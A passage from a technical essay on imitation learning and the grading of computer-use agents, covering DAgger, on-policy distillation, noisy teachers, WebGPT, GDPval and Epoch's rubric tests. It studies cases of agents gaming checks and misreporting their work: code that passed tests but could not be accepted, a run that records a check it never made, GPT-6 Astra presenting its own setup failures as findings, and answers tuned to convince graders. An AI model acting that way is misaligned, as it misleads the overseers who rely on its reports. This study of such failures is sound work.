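| Runs that depart from the clerk, 50 steps | 0.1% | 18% |
| Runs that depart from the clerk, 500 steps | 0.1% | 87% |

Training selects B because it has the lower loss. A is much closer to the clerk, but the loss penalises it heavily for the one run it gets badly wrong. Longer runs raise both losses in the same proportion, so training still selects B even as B becomes less likely to finish a run without an error. If a model in the class had matched the clerk in both kinds of run, training would have selected that model instead, given enough recordings.

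Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest log loss can be worse than the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to T, as measured by squared Hellinger distance. This factor may have no limit if some model in the class gives zero probability to an action that the demonstrator takes. They remove this second problem by mixing the demonstrator's probabilities into the loss. That is practical when the demonstrator is another model, which can supply the probabilities, but a human demonstrator can't report exactly how likely they were to take each action.

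Growth in proportion to T is harder to avoid. They prove that it affects any method that adds up separate losses for each step, although their proof uses a case where the best model's own error is extremely small. A method that compares whole trajectories avoids it in principle, so the recordings contain enough information. But that method has to search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models. For a simplified kind of language model, they show that no efficient method can do very much better, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe. More computation can give a partial improvement, at least with a vocabulary of two tokens.

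### Actions on a continuous scale

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that imitation can perform much worse when actions lie on a continuous scale. The guarantees for discrete actions, such as choosing between Approve and Reject, depend on the model matching the demonstrator exactly most of the time. That is not feasible for a continuous action such as a steering angle, because the model will nearly always be slightly off.

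An imitator's errors can grow quickly even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, and the demonstrator responds smoothly and predictably to each situation. In some tasks that meet these conditions, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the task length T, than the errors achievable on the recordings. This applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

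The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each has a demonstrator whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. An imitator that copies the demonstrator closely will destabilise one of the two systems, and it cannot determine which one it is in. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing at first produced larger errors than cloning but eventually did better than every trained policy, because its errors did not accumulate.

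These are worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations and the demonstrator keeps the system stable. Action chunking, in which the model commits to several actions at a time, also reduced the errors in their simulations.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on the obvious explanation that chunks help by leaving the model with fewer decisions. In the paper's worst case, the error of an ordinary policy grows as 2ᵀ over T steps, while chunks of k actions reduce the growth to (k+1)^(T/k). For 50 steps and chunks of ten, that is a reduction from about 10¹⁵ to about 160,000. But making fewer decisions is not necessary for this reduction, because a policy that still decides at every step, and predicts each action from an earlier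 situation, gets exactly the same one.

Many models turn continuous actions into tokens, as FDM-1 does when it sorts mouse movements into 49 bins. This rounding adds an error that more data cannot remove. Cao and Xie prove that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy responds smoothly to changes in the situation. Fixed bins are safer in this respect than groupings learned from data. Learned groupings can have a small average error on the recordings and still produce abrupt changes of action, which can lead to large losses.

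Small errors in position usually matter less in office software than with a robot arm. A click that lands ten pixels from where the clerk clicked usually still hits the same button, so the next screen is identical. The results on continuous actions matter more for drawing, dragging and resizing, where a small difference stays on the screen.

### Language-model agents on long tasks

Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that growing errors are a fundamental limitation of models that produce one token at a time. The results from OSWorld and OpenCUA don't fit the simplest version of this idea, in which every step has the same chance of a fatal error and success therefore falls exponentially with the length of the task.

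OpenCUA's test of single actions measures something close to ε, because the model sees screens that a person's actions produced. OpenCUA-32B, trained by imitation alone, scored 79.1% on this test. If every action marked wrong made the whole task fail, the model would finish about 1.3% of tasks as long as the average AgentNet recording, but it finished 34.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Those tasks may need fewer steps, but the gap is so large that many of the supposed errors must have been harmless or reversible. Some were probably good actions that the annotators had not listed.

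Success rates on longer tasks also fall less than a constant error rate would predict. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 83.5% of the two-minute OSWorld tasks. If its chance of a fatal error were constant per minute of human work, it would succeed on about 0.02% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take about 48 times as long. Its actual success rate on them is 20.6%, roughly a thousand times higher. The drop is still severe, and distribution shift is only one possible reason for it, since the longer tasks are also harder in other ways.

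Repeated attempts give some idea of how many failures are due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA agent solved 20.1% of tasks in a single attempt and 38.6% at least once in sixteen attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the second figure would have been 97%. Only about a quarter of the agent's failures were on tasks it solved in another attempt, which suggests that difficulty mattered more than bad luck. But the attempts were not independent, because deliberate randomness was turned off, so the agent may have made the same early slip and gone wrong in the same way every time.

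To separate the effect of shift from that of difficulty, an experiment must keep the tasks the same and change the situations used in training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this for conversations in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. One version was trained on fixed logs of past conversations, and the other on conversations the model itself was having. Both versions used reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures how much performance is lost by training on someone else's situations, not by imitation.

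Accuracy was 85.0% when the model trained on the fixed logs and 89.3% when it trained on its own conversations. It rose to 91.5% when those conversations used a more realistic simulated student, itself trained by cloning. Training the model on its own conversations therefore removed at most 6.5 of the 15 percentage points of error, and part of that gain came from the better student. The 4.3-point gain with the original student is also uncertain, because it comes from three runs whose results varied by several points.

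On a second task, helping a user edit a document, training on the model's own conversations lowered its score for overlap with the intended text from 33.8 to 26.1. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to simulated users who accept bad edits, which teaches the model to produce them. With the more realistic user, the score was 34.6, too close to 33.8 to show that distribution shift had been hurting the model's performance on this task.

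## Correcting the model in situations it reached itself

The clerk's recordings contain no example of someone correcting the supplier from Harland & Sons to Harland Ltd. On-policy correction supplies such examples. The learner does the task, and a teacher provides the correct action for the situations the learner reached. The teacher was a person in some early experiments, but in recent work on language models it is usually a stronger model, so the learner also picks up that model's way of working.

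### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues presented the standard method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in 2011. With a clerk as the teacher, it works like this:

1. The clerk does the task while software records it, and a trainer fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy does the task.
3. For every situation that came up, the clerk gives the action they would have taken there.
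4. The trainer adds these pairs of situation and action to all the earlier ones.
5. The trainer fits a new policy to the whole collection.
6. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the clerk's action can replace the policy's at randomly chosen points, less often in later rounds. Without these replacements, a poor early policy may fill the collection with situations that a better policy would never reach. The loss is the same as in cloning, and only the situations in the training data differ.

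The guarantee builds on the theorem about recoverable errors, which requires a low error rate in the situations that the clone's own actions lead to. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

extra cost ≤ uTε_N + a constant.

As before, u is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance on the task if the teacher then takes over. ε_N is the lowest average loss that a single policy, chosen in hindsight, can achieve over the situations from all N rounds.

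The proof treats each round as a test of the current policy, because the new situations are ones that policy has just reached. A "no-regret" training method is one whose average loss over these tests approaches ε_N. The policies can't all be worse than their average, so at least one must do about that well in the situations it reaches itself.

This requires four things. First, the training method has to be no-regret. Refitting to all the data qualifies if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that other methods, such as gradient descent, can also qualify. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so the proof doesn't strictly cover language models. Second, some available policy has to fit the teacher's answers. Otherwise ε_N stays high, as it would if the clerk relied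 on knowledge that isn't on the screen. Third, the teacher has to give an answer for every situation the policy reached. Fourth, mistakes have to be easy to recover from. If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the task, u grows with T and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic bound for plain cloning.

In the racing game, a person supplied the steering for about 1,000 pictures a lap, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. At five steering decisions a second, the 15 rounds required roughly 50 minutes of steering. In a second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The plain clone therefore got stuck whenever it was right against one, and DAgger taught it to get free. The benefit was smaller in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A misread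 letter changes only a small part of the next input, so there was less distribution shift to correct.

### What it asks of people

DAgger suits steering because a driver can look at one picture and answer with one movement. Correcting an office task is much harder. A clerk is shown a payment form that the clone has half completed, and has to notice that the supplier is wrong before they can say "go back". The clone doesn't carry out that answer and may select another order instead. The clerk then has to say what to do on that screen too, although they would never have let the payment get that far.

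The clerk would also have to give about 3,700 answers in every round of 200 runs, if each run were as long as the average AgentNet task. Recording 200 demonstrations costs an employer much less, since the clerk has to process the invoices anyway. The employer would also need a test copy of the accounting system, because a half-trained clone can't practise on real payments.

*DADAgger* (2023) reduces the expert's work by consulting them only where several versions of the model disagree. This would miss mistakes that all the versions share, and versions trained on the same recordings may well share some.

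Another approach is to let the person take over. HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant designed for human experts, lets a driver take control when the situation looks unsafe and hand it back later. The robot experiment by Guo and colleagues also relied on human takeovers. Taking over is more natural than answering questions about someone else's run, because people see the effect of what they do. But it works only if they notice the error, and a skipped check is harder to notice than a robot missing a socket.

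*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* describes a third method, DART, in which software adds errors to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings show how the demonstrator recovers. This method doesn't require running the clone, but the clone may make different errors from the ones the software added.

### On-policy distillation

A language model can answer for every situation without getting tired. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is an early account of the method. A common choice of loss, used in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, is the reverse KL at each token:

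Σ_a π_student(a | s) log [π_student(a | s) / π_teacher(a | s)],

where s is the text the student has written so far and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole response. Thinking Machines Lab matched a result of the Qwen3 models on reasoning tests for a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using this method or a close variant.

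Reverse KL penalises a student only slightly for dropping the teacher's rare actions. Suppose the teacher opens the purchase order in 5% of cases that look alike, and the student does so once in 10,000. The reverse KL is only 0.05 nats, while the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's actions as cloning does, is 0.26 nats. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for doing what the teacher wouldn't, so a check the teacher makes only occasionally can disappear during training.

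A teacher model that scores higher doesn't always teach the student better. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student did not encounter in training. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, finds that the teacher's guidance is considerably more useful on the student's wrong attempts than on its correct ones, where it tends to be noise.

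### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, May 2026) applied the original algorithm to agents that fix software bugs. The students were two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Each turn used either the student's or the teacher's action, chosen at random, and the probability of using the teacher's fell towards zero over training. The teacher supplied the training label at every turn, including those where the student's action was used.

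They compared this with four other ways of training, and tested the results on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues:

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
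| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Plain cloning produced more than 70% of DAgger's total gain at both model sizes. Much of what it taught was to finish a run by submitting a fix, which the 4B model did in 97.6% of runs after cloning, up from 52.1%. Training on situations the student reached itself added another 4.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. DAgger beat on-policy distillation at both sizes, but the exact margin is uncertain because a score around 25% on 466 tasks has a standard error of about two points. The reinforcement learning result is a weak comparison because that training used only 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on a pool of 2,338.

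Li and colleagues also measured distribution shift directly, by comparing the 4B student's token probabilities with the teacher's in situations the student reached. With cloning, the gap between them (reverse KL) fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The teacher's turns were especially useful early on. After 3,000 training samples, the DAgger student solved 20 of 100 test tasks, compared with 13 for the on-policy distillation student, probably because a weak student working alone soon reaches situations from which it can learn little.

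### Teachers who slip

The theorem by Foster and colleagues, in which the number of recordings needed does not depend on the length of the task, assumes that the learner should copy the demonstrator exactly. An employer would rather have a clone of the clerk without the clerk's slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, from June 2026, shows that this can be far harder to learn from recordings. It describes the recorded behaviour as

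π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s),

where π* is the clean expert, η is the share of steps with a slip, and ν gives the probability of each wrong action.

In the worst case, the number of recordings needed to match the clean expert grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−T. The reason is that a slip can lead to situations that reveal nothing about what the clean expert would have done later in the task. Only recordings without an earlier slip are then informative about the last steps, and their share shrinks exponentially with T. The formula multiplies the number of recordings by these factors:

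| Slips per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 13 | 28,500 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 194 | 1.4 billion |

This holds even if the trainer knows how often the expert slips and in what way. A trainer who is content to copy the expert, slips included, doesn't face this problem.

Interaction removes the exponential growth. The learner runs the task, and the expert says what they would do at each step. Because nobody carries out the expert's answers, a slip spoils one answer but does not change the situations that follow. The number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of T, and a slip rate of η multiplies it by 1/(1 − η)². At a slip rate of 5%, that factor is 1.1 however long the task is. If the clean expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the number of rounds need not depend on T, and the trainer need not know the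 slip rate. The expert only has to give the right action more often, by some margin, than any particular wrong one.

The paper tests this on a small model that adds 31 numbers step by step. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and once it did, it produced random tokens from then on. Neither cloning nor standard on-policy distillation learned anything from it in over a million interactions. A modified form of distillation, in which the student always writes its most probable token instead of drawing one at random, reached perfect accuracy. This change reduces the random errors that lead the student to situations where the teacher's answers are useless. Interaction therefore helps only in situations where the teacher can still guide the student.

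Human demonstrators do slip, and the tasks an employer would most like to automate are often long, but the noise model fits only some slips. It suits typos, which the paper mentions, and clicks on a neighbouring button. Its slip rate is the same in every situation, whereas a clerk who is tired or choosing between two suppliers with similar names probably slips more often. A clerk who has misread a name may also act on the misreading for several steps.

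The worst case is probably too pessimistic for people who notice their slips. If a clerk mistypes an amount, corrects it and carries on, the rest of the recording is as informative as any other. But the model is too optimistic about settled habits. If a clerk wrongly believes that credit notes need no check, the wrong action is the most common one, and they will give the same wrong answer when asked. Interaction can't reveal that mistake or distinguish it from a shortcut that the head of accounts approves of. People may also make more slips when they answer questions about someone else's half-finished work, which would reduce the benefit of interaction.

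### Corrections from models that give only text

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide. Two projects on computer-use agents used only the text a closed model produced.

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) began with 312 tasks that two people recorded in one day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a reason for each human action, then proposed nine other actions it might take at the same point, none of which was carried out. Claude supplied nine in ten of the actions in the roughly 27,000 examples used to train the resulting agent, PC Agent-E.

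On WindowsAgentArena-V2, a set of 141 Windows tasks, the scores were:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 14.9% |
| Human actions with Claude's reasons | 17.2% |
| 3,120 complete runs by Claude | 26.2% |
| Human actions plus nine of Claude's per step | 36.0% |

The agent improved from 14.9% to 36.0%, a relative gain of 141%, and passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own 32.6%. The human actions alone brought only about three more completed tasks, but the recordings still mattered because Claude's suggestions helped much more along a route that a person had found than in Claude's own runs. He and colleagues attribute this to the errors that build up when Claude works alone. But they trained on all of Claude's runs, apparently without removing the failures, so filtering might have narrowed the gap.

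DAgger trains the learner on an expert's actions in situations the learner itself reached. PC Agent-E is instead trained on a model's actions in situations people reached, so it gets no practice in situations that only it would reach. When testers raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, its score fell to 31.4%, because it often carried on after finishing and undid its own work. He et al. attribute this to the recordings, which were mostly short and gave little practice in stopping.

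*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (October 2026) uses situations the learner reached itself. A small web agent first clones GPT-5.5's successful runs, then attempts the tasks itself. For each failed run, GPT-5.5 finds the first mistake and rewrites the agent's reasoning, plan, notes and action at every step from there on. GPT-5.5 works from the pages the agent actually reached, so it has to say what to do in the middle of someone else's mistake, which is very laborious for people.

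GPT-5.5's wording makes the rewritten reasoning much less probable under the small model than the rewritten actions, so the corrected action accounts for only a few percent of the loss. The remedy is to show GPT-5.5 samples of the small model's writing and ask it to write in that style. Training also gives more weight to the sentences that make the corrected action more probable.

On TimeWarp, a benchmark of websites in designs from different eras, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 29.8% of tasks after cloning, 30.4% with reinforcement learning and 41.1% with the rewritten failures. GPT-5.5 completed 70.9%. When the corrections kept GPT-5.5's style, the agent completed only 33.0%. When the agent corrected itself, it completed 24.3%, less than after cloning alone. On live websites, every trained agent completed less than 8% of tasks.

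### Whose behaviour the learner copies

Models made all the corrections in these recent experiments. The only human actions came from the people who recorded PC Agent-E's 312 tasks, so the higher scores come from imitation, but mostly of models.

A small calculation shows what this can do to a procedure. Suppose a clerk always opens the purchase order, while Claude, given the same complete-looking invoice, goes straight to payment nine times out of ten. With one human action and nine of Claude's at each step, the policy with the lowest cloning loss opens the order with probability

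0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

An agent that takes its most probable action will then never check, even though every human demonstration included the check. Recording more invoices won't help if each new step also comes with nine of Claude's suggestions.

A teacher model passes on its habits to the student. LMSYS (2026) distilled a teacher that solves mathematics problems briefly into a student that wrote at length. After the first update, the student's responses dropped from about 18,600 tokens to mostly between 5,500 and 6,700, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%. LMSYS wanted shorter responses, but the same training would also transfer an unwanted habit. In the web study, scrolling fell by 99.7% after GPT-5.5's corrections. That is harmless for an agent that receives the page as text, but scrolling may be the only way for an agent that works from screenshots to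 read the second page of an invoice.

The teacher can also help the agent follow the intended procedure more faithfully. If the clerk skips checks that the written rule requires, a teacher model with the rule in its instructions could restore them. However, it would restore them in every case, including those where the department has good reasons for an unwritten exception. None of these experiments measured whether the agents followed anyone's procedure.

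A model could find the first mistake in each failed run and the clerk could correct it, so the clerk would give one answer per failure instead of one per step. The Apple study's finding about wrong attempts suggests that these answers would be the most valuable. But somebody has to know which runs failed. An agent that pays a genuine invoice without checking it has still completed the task, so its run would never reach the clerk.

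## Grading imitators against human rubrics, and training on the grades

How the employer grades the assistant's work determines whether anyone notices a skipped check. Developers mostly use four kinds of grade: how many actions match a recording, whether the result passes an automatic test, which of two results a person prefers, and how the work scores on a rubric, a written list of criteria. Each kind misses some faults, and this matters more when a developer also trains on the grades, because training makes whatever scored well more common.

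### Two runs and four kinds of grade

Suppose the clerk pays a genuine invoice in ten actions, one of which opens the purchase order from a menu. One assistant finds the order through the search box and uses some keyboard shortcuts, so four of its ten actions differ from the clerk's, but it makes the same check. Another copies the clerk's other nine actions but never opens the order. Both pay the right amount to the right supplier, and both write "matched to purchase order" in the payment record.

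| Grade | Finds the order by search | Never opens the order |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the clerk's actions | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Automatic test of the payment | Pass | Pass |
| Preference between the payment records | Tie | Tie |
| Rubric for the record: "states that the order matches" | Full marks | Full marks |
| Rubric for the run: "opened the order before paying" | Full marks | Loses the item |

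Scoring the two assistants by how closely they match the recorded actions ranks them in the wrong order. Annotators can reduce the problem by listing other acceptable actions, as they did for AgentNetBench, but they won't think of every valid way to do a task.

The automatic test would catch a wrong amount, but it can't tell these assistants apart because their payments are identical. It also covers only what someone has turned into code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that tried to resolve real issues in software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems, then read some of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged.

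A preference can reflect qualities nobody wrote down, such as whether a report is pleasant to read, but it is a single verdict without a reason, and it depends on what the grader can see. A rubric shows which criterion the work failed, and it can include a step of the procedure. But someone has to think of the criterion first, and the grader needs a log of the run to apply it. For example, a rubric that covers only the payment record gives full marks to a false statement.

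### WebGPT: cloning, then human preferences

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) compared cloning with training on human grades. They fine-tuned three sizes of the language model GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, to answer questions by browsing the web. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The assistant used a text-only browser with a few commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

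GPT-3 could not use this browser at first because it did not know the commands. Contractors therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of around 15 minutes each. They saw essentially the same information as the model, which limited how much they could rely on knowledge it lacked. Cloning these recordings taught the model to browse and answer questions.

The contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, each pair answering the same question. They judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. To judge accuracy, they marked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without having to research the subject themselves. They then gave a final verdict. Training used only this verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. The detailed marks resembled a rubric, but when Nakano and colleagues trained a model to predict some of them as well as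 the verdicts, its accuracy on the verdicts did not improve significantly.

From the verdicts they trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to satisfy

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model learned from about 16,000 of the comparisons, and the remaining ones served to test it.

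Nakano and colleagues used the scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the clone answers the same question n times, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. This requires no further training but takes n times as much computation per question. They also trained the clone further by reinforcement learning, using the scores as rewards and subtracting a penalty when the model's probabilities moved away from the clone's. A model that moves too far can learn to give answers that score well with the reward model but not with people.

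People preferred the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 from the clone to a single answer from the clone 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning to the clone's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods improved little on selection alone. Selection may have done better because the clone can visit many more websites over 64 attempts, and the reward model can then compare what it found. Nakano and colleagues had also trained the reward model mainly on answers from cloning and selection, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

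### Why a clone should win only half the time

Contractors preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to ones the demonstrators had written 56% of the time. A perfect clone would have scored 50%, counting ties as half a win, because its answers would vary in quality exactly as the demonstrators' do.

Nakano and colleagues note an exception: a clone can beat its demonstrators if it is less noisy than they are. Suppose the demonstrators write a good answer 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. A clone that always writes the good answer ties with the former and beats the latter, so its score is

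0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 60%.

The "clean-up effect" in Bain and Sammut's flight experiments worked in the same way. WebGPT also reduced noise by sampling its words at a temperature of 0.8, which makes probable words even more probable. Tuning the temperature and the length of cloning training closed much of the gap that Nakano and colleagues first saw between cloning and reinforcement learning.

The results also give a rough estimate of how well imitation worked by itself. On the reward scale, a 68% preference is a lead of 0.75 points and a 56% preference is a lead of 0.24. If all the preferences fit one scale, the clone was 0.51 points behind the demonstrators, and people would have preferred its answers to theirs about 37% of the time. The same calculation gives 45% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The model could not operate the browser before imitation, which therefore brought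 it most of the way to the demonstrators' level. It surpassed them once selection based on people's judgments was added.

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the reward score by about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, matching the gain from selection would have taken nearly six doublings, or more than fifty times as many demonstrations.

As cloning went on, the reward score usually kept rising after the loss on held-out demonstrations had reached its lowest point, so the model that matched the recordings most closely was usually not the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues therefore used the reward score to decide when to stop training.

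The human standard in these results came from few people, with five of the 56 contractors supplying about half of the data. To test the assistant against a different standard, Nakano and colleagues removed the references from its answers and gave new contractors only brief instructions. These contractors preferred the assistant's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

The grading procedure also had a weakness that more contractors would not have fixed. The contractors judged whether references supported the claims, so a model could score well by quoting passages they would find convincing, even if those passages misrepresented the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this when WebGPT accepted the assumptions built into questions. In an example they chose to show a failure, someone asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will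 succeed, and WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Professional work in GDPval

OpenAI later applied the same kind of comparison to professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with a human expert's, with neither labelled. The graders could sometimes guess which was the model's, because Grok occasionally gave its own name.

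Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as or better than the expert's. GPT-5 scored 39.0%. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

These figures count a tie as a success, while WebGPT's count it as half a success. If two equally good workers tied in 10% of comparisons, each would score 55% by GDPval's method, so Claude's 47.6% was further from parity than it looks. GPT-5.2's 70.9% is above parity unless the graders called more than about 42% of comparisons a tie. A faithful clone of the professionals would only reach parity, so GPT-5.2 must have had some other advantage, such as less noise, knowledge from elsewhere or training on grades. The score can't show which, because it reflects all of the model's training.

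A newer comparison with people is harder to find. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not include GDPval results. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 public tasks to rate models against one another. In the second version of this test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer the newer model's work about 44% of the time. Yet GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in Artificial Analysis' general index. It took 24 turns per task, while its predecessor took 45. It may have done less checking, but a rating of the finished product can't confirm that.

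A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing product was, so a catastrophic failure counts as one loss in the win rate, the same as a report with an ugly layout. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the products that had lost for GPT-5. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, 3% of all the ratings, included wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, roughly 2% of all its products may have been catastrophic.

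Many of GPT-5's losses came from formatting, so Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to turn every page into an image and check for cut-off or hard-to-read text before submitting anything. This written rule, without any demonstrations, raised the share of runs in which the model inspected its products from 15% to 97%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Although the model now almost always inspected its work, 64% of the PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

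GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Its tasks state precisely what the person wants and exclude work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The case in Suchman's accounting office would hardly fit this format. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on GDPval and two similar benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

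### Grading by an employer's own standard

Brand and Burnham work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that has also tried assessing models on its staff's work. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks, including GDPval, are a poor way to predict when AI will be able to do someone's job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, then turned some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, into a test. Its rubrics contain the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

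Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the same work from an employee. Finishing the other 35% could take a person more than 35% of the usual time, since models may meet the easy items and miss the hard ones. A rubric average, like an average loss, can hide failure at an essential step. If a rubric for paying invoices had twenty equally weighted items, an assistant that never checked the purchase order could still score 95%.

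A stricter method counts only work that meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents. But under this method, good work can fail because of one trivial or badly worded criterion. An employer could instead make a few criteria compulsory and average the scores on the rest.

One of Epoch's tasks shows that work can look complete when it isn't. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, but it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would have passed a rubric that required only a clear finding supported by data. A grader had to look at how the experiment worked to see that the failures came from a mistake in the setup.

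Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports the newest results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

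Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, so the percentages are weak evidence about accounting. An accounts department would get more use from the method. The head of accounts could write down what they would accept from a new clerk and grade the assistant's runs against it, with the purchase order check as a compulsory item. Writing this down would also force the department to decide whether known suppliers are exempt from the check.

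### How far graders agree

Rubric grades and preference judgments are only as consistent as the people or models that make them. In GDPval, two experts who graded the same product agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time by a similar count, and graders who picked winners at random would agree 50% of the time.

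A simple model shows what 71% implies. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, and each expert independently reaches it with probability q. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82.

A single expert would therefore be wrong nearly one time in five. This estimate ignores ties and assumes all comparisons are equally hard, which they are not. Some disagreements may also have no right verdict, because one expert values brevity and another wants detail. When new experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's product better in 23% of ratings.

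Expert grading is also slow. Assessing one product took 109 minutes on average, while doing the task took 404. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the 61% that loses, the average time per task is about

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

where the 5 minutes are the model's own working time. That saves only 11%, although GPT-5 produces a first version about 90 times faster than the expert.

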